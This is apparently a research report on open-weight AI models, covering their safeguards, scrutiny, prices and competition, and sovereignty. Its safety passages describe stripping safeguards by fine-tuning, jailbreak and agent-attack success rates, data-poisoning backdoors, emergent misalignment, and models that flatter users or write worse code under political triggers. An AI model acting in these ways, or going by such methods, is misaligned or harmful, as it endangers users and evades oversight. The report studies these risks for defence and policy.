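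A newer idea is to confine certain skills to separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the published weights. A developer could still offer the complete model to approved customers. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. The table gives examples from each stage of a model's life.

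| Stage | Current practice or research | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Filtering out broad scientific fields | Filtering in many languages, and separating harmful skills from closely related useful ones |
| Evaluation | Altering a model before release, as an attacker might | Agreeing which alterations to test, and testing thousands of modified models |
| Release | Keeping part of the model on the developer's server | Preventing users from reconstructing the missing part, and avoiding delays |
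| Monitoring | Hiding an identifying mark in the weights | Making the mark survive compression and fine-tuning |

Some of the proposed solutions are far from practical. Homomorphic encryption, for example, would let people run an encrypted model without reading its weights, and the developer would still control access. But current systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, tens of thousands of times as many.

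Developers also report little use of the methods that exist. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models or model families, each from a different organisation. Six of the developers described, at least briefly, curating data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing a model after deliberately tampering with it. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing modified copies. Some may have used these methods without saying so, but the incentive to develop them is weak because the developer pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to potential victims who aren't its customers.

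### Z.ai's two-week delay

The timing of a release matters more if the safeguards in the weights are weak. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios, selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. Tse and colleagues say Z.ai then offered wider access through its API. Z.ai announced the weights on 28 August, according to a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng.

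It is unclear what changed in those two weeks. Z.ai had said it would test and strengthen its controls. It released the weights under a new licence with a security review for the largest hosting companies, but this is unlikely to deter criminals. The model card gives benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no safety evaluation and no account of any change made during the delay. A month later, Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards most of the time using simple techniques. Nobody has published the same test on the August version, so the delay may have brought some improvement.

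The two-week delay gave defenders a little more time. AISI estimates that those with access to the best closed models already had four to seven months to find and repair flaws before open-weight models caught up in hacking, so the delay added roughly a tenth. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, so many of the vulnerabilities that Z.ai's partners had found were probably still unrepaired when the weights came out.

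Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. A pause like Z.ai's is most valuable if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the tests go badly. Z.ai had announced the approximate release date before the tests were complete.

### The November 2026 framework

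Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. In November 2026 it and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Judgement of the risk | Recommended release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Release in stages or only to approved users |
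| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't watch over it after release. They also want developers to judge a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, by what it could do after a well-resourced attacker fine-tuned it. But their framework sets no numerical limits and relies on a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, its likely attackers, its surroundings and society's defences. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it belonged in.

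The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. Tse and colleagues say there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes this risk worse than closed release, and promise to add it if evidence appears. They may be right about how likely a model is to misbehave, but their position is less convincing about what happens next, because nobody can switch off every private copy of an open-weight model the way a closed developer can switch off its own. The framework keeps limits for loss of control from an earlier document, so a model that crossed one would still belong in the red zone.

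Many closed developers have similar policies, promising particular safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Zhang notes that these policies are largely untested and that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to withhold weights. Tests alone can't settle that decision. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

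### Prevention, delay and higher costs

Withholding the weights is the only measure that reliably prevents people from modifying them, and it works only as long as nobody steals them. Z.ai's staged release delayed the point at which people could modify its model. Technical safeguards mostly make misuse harder or more expensive, and how much that helps depends on who is attempting it.

If removing a safeguard took $50,000 worth of computing and expert work, few individual criminals would pay for it. But Tse and colleagues warn that one well-funded group could remove the safeguard once and upload the altered model for everyone else to download for free. Hosting sites can delete such uploads, but Casper and colleagues note that the sites struggle to find all the models that break their rules.

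Making safeguards harder to remove is more useful when attackers work in secret and don't share their tools, and when money isn't the only obstacle. To restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker needs suitable scientific texts and enough expertise to recognise a wrong answer. That could stop a novice who might easily have used a model trained only to refuse. Filtering may therefore be worthwhile in biology even though experts can defeat it. Developers of strong coding models have no comparable way to prevent their use for hacking, so their main safeguard is still the decision whether to publish.

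## Do published weights bring more scrutiny?

Published weights let outsiders examine a model's internals, repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and test it without asking the developer. Researchers use this access heavily, though mostly on small models. Their findings help users less reliably than fixes to open-source software do, because a single fault in a model's weights is hard to correct and old copies stay in use.

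### Looking inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. Researchers who have the weights can record and change these numbers.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues used this access in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Another team had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning an open-weight Qwen model on bad medical advice. They then took the model's average activations during harmful answers and subtracted the average during acceptable ones. This gave them a direction, d (scaled to length 1), which they removed from the activations, h, as the model ran:

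h′ = h − (h · d) d

The term h · d measures how far the activations h point in the harmful direction d. For example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), then h · d is 3, and removing the direction leaves (0, 4). With this direction removed, the model gave far fewer harmful answers. Removing the same direction also worked on versions fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice, so these versions probably share a mechanism. The team could not have found this by reading answers alone.

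Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), for example, Cyberey and Evans studied smaller models distilled from R1, which often skipped their usual reasoning on politically sensitive questions. They found a direction in the activations linked to this "thought suppression" and could get the models to reason and answer again by pushing the activations the opposite way.

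*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to a model's weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in about 67% of these papers, examined its internals in 27% and compressed it in 27%. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers. Researchers who fine-tune a closed model through an API learn little about how the model changes.

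Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that researchers will study its internals. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about models, draws on papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025. Most of the papers relied on correlations, such as comparing a measurement across models, and only a minority reported experiments that altered a model's internals. Most of the findings from those experiments concerned open models.

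### How much research uses open weights

Nobody appears to have counted safety research separately, but figures exist for science as a whole. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446, published since January 2023, that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used only one model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. Overall, about 72% of that half-year's papers used open weights.

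Researchers may have chosen open-weight models for reasons other than openness. The recent growth in use came mainly from Chinese models such as Qwen, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had more than twice the odds of choosing an open-weight model, and some of them may have picked whichever model was cheapest or worked best in Chinese.

The research also concentrates on small models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that the median open-weight model had 8 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. In Dunivin's data, which end just before K3 came out, only 4.8% of the papers comparing several families included any Kimi model. Anyone may inspect the largest open-weight models, but few academic groups can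 afford to run them, so these models probably get much less outside scrutiny than their public availability would suggest.

### Repeating an experiment

Developers often shut down closed models before other researchers can check results that depend on them. Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of these, 71.6% used at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and about a third used one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from these companies had been shut down. The true figures are probably higher, because only 14% of mentions of these models gave the exact version.

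A developer can also change a closed model without changing its name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if numbers were prime. Scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun that part of the test.

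Someone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version indefinitely. Dong and colleagues used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to find the model names in the 74,029 papers they studied, so others can repeat the count with the same model. Their results could still differ slightly, because hardware, software and compression affect a model's answers. Researchers have to record which version they downloaded and keep the files, because a developer can replace or delete the public copy.

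### What outside tests have found

Outsiders have found both political censorship and security weaknesses in open-weight models. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when requests had no political content, and 27.2% of the time when it was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

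CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's online service, so the behaviour had to come from the weights. In a closed product, it could also have come from a filter or from hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and see no reliable way for outsiders to solve it with closed models. But CrowdStrike couldn't tell why R1 behaved this way. It suspected an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. DeepSeek's training data might confirm or rule this out, but it is unpublished.

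CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models two months earlier. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. CAISI is an American government body judging a Chinese competitor, but American open-weight models have also done badly in security tests. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that attacks on agents running gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70% of the time when the harmful request came directly, and 32.8% when it came through material the agent was working with. All the closed models in that comparison were safer.

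Most of these tests only required sending prompts, which researchers can also do through an API. But when they have the weights, the developer can't block their accounts, change the model partway through testing or read the results as they come in.

Outside testing matters more because many developers do little testing themselves. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper recommends for such models, and most met none. But outsiders who rely on published weights can do the missing testing only after the release.

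### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often argue that publishing weights makes AI more secure, much as publishing source code does for software. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes open systems as "open to scrutiny by anyone and easier to evaluate". Frank adds that an open ecosystem will find and patch security flaws faster.

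Software has good examples of such scrutiny. In March 2024 an engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a compression program used across Linux. He published his findings, and within days the main Linux distributions withdrew the infected versions.

A backdoor in a model would be harder to deal with at almost every stage. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain phrase or other trigger appears. Researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple one, even in a model with 13 billion weights. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, set out why outsiders would struggle to find and remove it:

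| | Open-source software | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | People write code for other people to read | The numbers have no clear link to the model's behaviour |
| Checking its origin | Anyone can rebuild many programs and compare them bit by bit | Retraining is expensive and gives different weights each time |
| Repairing it | Often a few changed lines | Further training may only hide the fault |
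| Spreading the repair | Automatic updates reach most users | Each holder decides, and altered copies may not accept the update |

The incentives to update differ too. People install a browser update because otherwise they may be hacked themselves. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version, and updates by honest users don't protect the victims.

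Closed developers can act on outside criticism more effectively. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

The comparison with software holds in some respects. The programs that load and run a model are ordinary code, and reviewers can find malicious instructions in them. People who download a model can also repair their own copies. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published R1, the search company Perplexity released a version it had fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. People could switch to that version, but the original was still available and censored.

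Attackers can benefit from the same access. Zingg and colleagues note that attacks designed with a model's weights tend to work better than those designed without them, and that some also work against other models. Published weights make it easier for outsiders to find faults, but Frank's claim that those faults get patched faster is doubtful.

### Training data and fully open models

James Landay of Stanford argues that weights alone aren't enough for science. Without the training data and code, he told Stanford HAI, researchers can't study how the data shape a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly the model represents different groups. They can only observe the finished system and guess at the causes of its behavior, as CrowdStrike had to do with R1. Frank replies that most users don't need to reproduce a model to benefit from its weights. This is true of a company that wants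 a cheap chatbot, but a researcher who wants to know why the chatbot treats some customers worse than others needs the training data and code too.

Ai2 publishes more than the weights of its OLMo models, which allows closer scrutiny. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced models with 7 and 32 billion weights in November 2025. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, they come with all the training data, the code, the training logs, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Researchers can trace an answer back to similar passages in the training data, or compare checkpoints to see when a bias first appeared. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, points out that others can also use the material to retrain the models from scratch.

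The five models in Ai2's newer Olmicro family have only 275 million to 2.7 billion weights (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*). Wiggers explains that training several sizes by the same method lets researchers study how learning changes with size, as many have done with EleutherAI's Pythia models since 2023. The Olmicro models are small enough for researchers to do this with modest computing resources.

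Fully open models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. The larger Olmo 3 has about a ninetieth as many weights as Kimi K3, so researchers can't use it to study behaviour that appears only in bigger or more capable models. Funding is one obstacle to building larger fully open models, although the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia have awarded Ai2 $152 million for open AI infrastructure, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Legal risk is another, because publishing the training data makes it easier for copyright holders to find their work in it and sue.

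Even with full openness, outsiders must trust the developer to some extent. Zingg and colleagues note that outsiders have no practical way to prove that a large model's published weights came from its published data. Methods for checking this have worked on models with about a billion weights but are still too expensive for frontier models.

### Access by contract

Developers of closed models could let researchers study them without publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues say that developers can give auditors full access before a release, when a bad result can still stop it. Contracts for such access could also cover the most capable models, whose weights are unlikely to be published.

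Outsiders can study even a model's internals without having their own copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in the US, lets researchers remotely read and change the activations of large open-weight models running on its computers. A closed developer could technically offer similar access to its own models.

Miller and colleagues point out that wider access could expose developers' trade secrets and hurt their revenue. Michaelov and colleagues say that reliable experiments would require a provider to promise a choice of exact versions, continued access to old ones and some assurance that none of these versions will change. They know of no provider that offers all of this. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't by itself let outsiders run them.

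A contract also lets the developer decide who gets access, what they may test and possibly what they may publish. The developer may refuse further access to a critic whose last report embarrassed it. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring access for independent auditors, but that still favours a few approved teams over a student with an unusual idea. Even a willing developer can't always guarantee access, as the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline showed.

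### Which kinds of scrutiny need weights

Michaelov and colleagues sort research by what it is trying to establish. The table extends their approach to data and training code.

| Aim | Ordinary API | Weights | Weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can give a certain answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test on the same model | Only while the provider keeps it unchanged | Yes | Yes |
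| Separate the model's behaviour from added filters | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Read and alter internal activity | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to its cause in training | No | Sometimes, by inference | Often |

A journalist needs only an account and one successful attempt to show that a chatbot will explain how to stalk someone. Published weights are most valuable for studying a model's internals and for checking results independently years later. Researchers could do much of this work under a good access contract with the developer, but they couldn't start without permission or be free to continue after the developer objects.

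Tests for dangerous abilities are most useful before anyone can download the model. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published it, which required Moonshot's cooperation. Open-weight developers, like closed ones, therefore need to give selected testers early access, even though everyone can examine the model later.

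## Do published weights bring more competition, and for whom?

Published weights have created a competitive market for running AI models. Customers can choose among dozens of hosts, and those who switch from a closed model to an open-weight one usually pay far less. There is less evidence that closed developers have cut their prices in response, and they still receive most of the revenue.

### How hosts compete

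Any company with suitable chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. A host that charges much more than its costs therefore risks losing customers to another host with the same model. Suppose a host rents a server for $64 an hour, the price Hyperstack charged for running Kimi K3, and the server produces 16 million tokens an hour (an invented figure):

$64 ÷ 16 million tokens = $4 per million tokens

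If other hosts charge $10 per million tokens, a host whose costs are $4 can charge $8 and still make a profit. Another can then offer $6, and so on until the price is close to $4. A host whose software gets twice as many tokens from the same server could charge as little as $2. Without that faster software, a host whose server is busy only half the time has costs of $8 per million tokens. Licence fees also raise the minimum price. Moonshot has asked large cloud companies for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, and a host that paid 30% would have to charge $5.71 to keep $4.

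The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found 14 open-weight models that were each sold by at least ten hosts. Most closed models had only one seller, and when a closed model had several, they charged almost the same price.

Hosts still charge quite different prices for the same open-weight model. Faster hosts tend to charge more, and some may save money by accepting shorter texts or storing the weights less precisely. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that quality also differs between hosts, depending on the task, and changes over time. The cheapest host may therefore provide worse service for the same model.

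### Have closed developers cut their prices?

Open-weight models could hold down closed developers' prices even if few customers switch, because those developers know their customers could leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this pressure is the main way open-weight models affect closed developers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. The effect is hard to test because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have charged if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

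List prices offer little support for it. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Weighted by use, open-weight models had a 10.5% chance of changing price in a given week, compared with 0.9% for closed ones. The pattern continued in 2026, when overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* recorded 732 changes in the 90 days to 19 November, 97% of them for open-weight models. But four in ten of these changes returned a model to an earlier price, so frequent changes don't necessarily mean falling prices.

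At the same benchmark score, open-weight models were 87% to 90% cheaper than closed ones in 2025. If open-weight models were forcing closed prices down towards their own, this gap should be shrinking. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of list prices, found no clear change in the gap from 2023 to November 2026. But its margin of error, from a 23% narrowing to an 86% widening each year, is too wide to show whether the gap is shrinking.

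Closed developers have made some large price cuts. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, about two weeks after DeepSeek released an improved R1. That November, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of Opus 4.1. Open-weight models may have contributed to both decisions, but OpenAI said it had found a more efficient way to run o3, and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro was already much cheaper. The cuts most clearly linked to open weights came from open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek's permanent 75% discount.

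Closed developers can also compete by offering a better model at the old price. Anthropic did this when it introduced Claude Sonnet 4 at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers got more for their money, though Anthropic faced competition from closed rivals as well as open ones.

The prices customers pay have fallen much faster than list prices. Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84%, from $0.88 to $0.14. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes 33% of this fall to caching, which lets customers pay less for text the model has already processed. It attributes another 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, 16% to a growing share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, and only about 3% to new models with lower launch prices. On this evidence, open weights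 have lowered prices mainly for people who switch to them.

### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending. Taking their share as 74%, the average price of a closed token relative to an open one was:

(74% of spending ÷ 22% of tokens) ÷ (26% of spending ÷ 78% of tokens) ≈ 10

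Customers therefore paid about ten times as much per token for closed models, presumably because they thought the results were worth it. Two studies of 2025 data help explain this. *State of AI* (2026) compared different models and found that those priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts selling the same model and found that a 10% lower price brought slightly more than 10% extra use. Price seems to matter much more when customers choose a host than when they choose a model.

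OpenRouter's customers, mostly application developers, are also unusually willing to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The data company YipitData found in spring 2026 that business customers of the big cloud services still strongly preferred frontier models.

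Another marketplace changed in the same direction, on a smaller scale. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models processed 56% of all tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026, passing half for the first time. The average price per token there fell by 23.2%. Such gains can reverse quickly. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share rose from about 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, then fell back to 25% by December as programmers adopted a cheap closed model from xAI.

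Mozilla estimates that 79% of developers now build with open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. That figure doesn't measure how much each developer uses them. Mozilla also found that open models account for about a third of the work and 4% of the money.

Company revenues differ even more. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion a year. That is about 230 times Z.ai's revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026, when it took in about $142 million. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because Anthropic's figure is based on its latest and best months, while Z.ai's is an average over six. By volume, however, the host Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

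### Why downloads mislead

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for roughly three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

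Use can also change without much effect on downloads. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, more than any family except Qwen. Yet Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025, at least among the ten most-used models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, reached a 27.2% share within weeks but barely appeared in the download figures.

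Lambert and Brand find that downloads and other measures of use generally move together. These measures are more reliable for tracking broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, than for ranking companies.

### Chinese and American shares

Chinese models lead by most measures, but governments building their own models have mostly started from American ones. The first two rows of the table use Lambert and Brand's counts, and the third uses OpenRouter's. The last row uses the Center for a New American Security's index of government-backed AI projects outside the US and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the Washington think tank's index, describes the results.

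| Measure | Period | Chinese | American | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| New models derived from others | February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | 4% |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter | December 2025 to November 2026 | at least 83% | – | – |
| Base models in government projects | up to January 2026 | 14% | 64% | 19% |

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for nearly all the Chinese lead in derived models. In February 2026, 69% of new derived models were based on Qwen. DeepSeek leads in use, with 46% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter over the year. It received only 31% of the spending on open models because its prices are low even for open-weight models.

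The government figures are based on only 36 uses of a base model, and they partly reflect older choices. Llama accounts for 14 of those uses, in countries including Saudi Arabia and Chile. Qwen was used in one project before 2025 and in one new project each quarter of 2025. Of those four newer projects, two were in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates.

### Who gains?

Start-ups that build AI agents gain a great deal from lower prices, since agents use far more tokens than people do. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at almost every step, so the average agent request on OpenRouter in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens. A job of 100 such requests uses about 8.6 million tokens. It costs about $1 at $0.12 per million, the average price for agents in early November, and about $10 at ten times that price. That difference matters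 to a start-up with thousands of customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's similar estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that published weights give firms control over their confidential data. This control may matter more to them than price. According to Brookings, published weights also suit products that can't wait for a distant server to reply, such as cars and rescue drones.

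Customers have more models to choose from, too. By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues had counted 75 developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter and 10 of closed ones, a number that hadn't changed since April. Most firms don't use this choice much. In Microsoft's cloud data, even among firms using several models, most did over 90% of their work with one. Being able to switch still helps a firm whose supplier raises prices or withdraws a model.

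Chip makers and cloud companies gain from the extra computing, whichever model customers choose. Hedlin reports that some developers who give their models away struggle to raise capital because investors doubt they can make money from free weights. Brookings notes that open-weight developers attract far less venture capital than OpenAI and Anthropic. If too few of them survive, customers could lose the low prices. Alderson, a software blogger, writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that he would pay ten times today's prices for AI, and that a few closed companies could charge him much more if open-weight models no longer held prices down.

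### Countries that want their own AI

When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, people abroad mainly saw a country using a "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The memo, based on a June workshop, reports that most governments don't expect to build everything themselves. They want reliable access to foreign AI and a fallback if they lose that access. An open-weight model on domestic servers can be that fallback if it is good enough for the job.

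A country needs computing capacity as well as a model. Europe has 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Brussels think tank CFG. A European ministry that runs Qwen in an American company's data centre still depends on that company and on American chips. CFG also warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

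Chinese open weights protect Europe against a sudden loss of service better than against falling behind. An American company can cut off an API customer in a day, but neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of Qwen running in Paris. They could stop the release of new versions, and after a year or two the old one might be too weak to be useful. A copy may also contain political bias or a backdoor that its European users can't find.

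CFG wants governments to buy from several European open-weight developers, using some of the roughly €2 trillion the EU's public sector spends on purchases each year. It doesn't want governments to insist on open models where closed ones are much better. European developers would have to improve quickly for this to work. CFG puts Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, and no government project in the index announced a new Mistral-based model after February 2025.

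Middle-sized countries could also pool their buying power and build a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware. Stanford FSI considers this possible but difficult, because many governments would have to agree on standards and the US might offer individual countries a better deal to stay out.

### Concentrated power

Supporters of open weights also make the political argument that if a few closed companies control the best AI, they can decide who uses it, for what and at what price. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that many of these companies' leaders are thoughtful but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system". Brookings worries that such companies would also influence regulators and keep new competitors out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects open models to reduce this danger by letting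 more people use and develop AI without depending on a few firms.

Elizabeth Seger, an AI governance researcher, and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper *Democratising AI* that wider access is only one part of sharing power. They distinguished between letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits and giving more people a say in its governance. A release can advance one of these aims and do little for another. For instance, Moonshot gave many people a powerful tool when it published Kimi K3, but people who might suffer from its misuse had no vote on the release.

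According to a summary by Aalborg University, Widder, West and Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* that even the most open AI doesn't guarantee democratic access, because a few companies own the computing power, good data are expensive to prepare, and large firms can use openness to their own advantage. The NTIA similarly warned that companies might invest in open models in ways that lead to further concentration.

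The figures for 2026 support much of this objection. Open weights have spread the use of AI widely, and thousands of people adapt existing models, but few can train a large one from scratch. Closed developers still receive most of the revenue. The supply of open-weight models is also concentrated. DeepSeek handles nearly half of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, and Qwen is the base for more than two thirds of new derived models.

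Still, DeepSeek has less power over its users than a closed developer with the same share. If it raised its prices or banned a customer, that customer could switch to another host of the same model the same day. DeepSeek's main power is deciding whether to release the weights of its next model.

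## Have open releases changed the direction of AI development?

There is good evidence that open releases have changed how other developers design and train their models. They have also helped developers with less computing power catch up, though the size of that effect is disputed. It is harder to show that they changed how closed developers behave. The evidence is weakest on whether open weights would defeat an attempt to slow AI development, because it consists mostly of forecasts.

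### What else changed in the same years

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if DeepSeek had not released R1. While open-weight models were improving, the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China, investment in AI grew enormously, and the US and Chinese governments came to see AI as a contest between them. A shortage of chips alone could explain why Chinese developers look for designs that need less computing power. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could explain why both release models more often.

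Statistics provide only limited evidence on this question. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared how long-term US bond yields moved around open and closed releases. Open models tend to be further behind the frontier, and Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to publish weights, so either factor could explain a difference in how yields moved. Neither did so consistently, but other factors linked to openness might, as the paper acknowledges.

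*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) tested whether LLaMA's release made language-model researchers more active on GitHub, where programmers share code. It compared the change in their activity with that of a comparison group. The researchers' activity fell in the week of the release and then rose. But OpenAI released GPT-4 18 days after Meta announced LLaMA, which could also have increased their activity. When the analysis stopped at 17 days, before GPT-4's release, the effect was smaller, and the paper says its data don't allow strong causal claims.

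### How one design reached six developers

Technical methods are easier to trace, because anyone can read the design of a published model. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier token, a step called attention. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts take a lot of computation.

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a model with a cheaper method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component called an indexer quickly scores all the earlier tokens, and the model does the full calculation only for the best 2,048. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 64. The indexer still has to look at everything, so the total saving is much smaller than that, but DeepSeek reported that its costs for long texts fell by more than half. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, lists the developers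 that then adopted the method or a close relative:

| Developer | First model with it | Date | Version of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | The original |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | DeepSeek's |
| MiniMax | M3 | by June 2026 | Selects blocks of tokens |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Selects groups of four tokens |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | August 2026 | DeepSeek's, with selections reused between layers |
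| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | autumn 2026 | DeepSeek's, combined with a method of its own |

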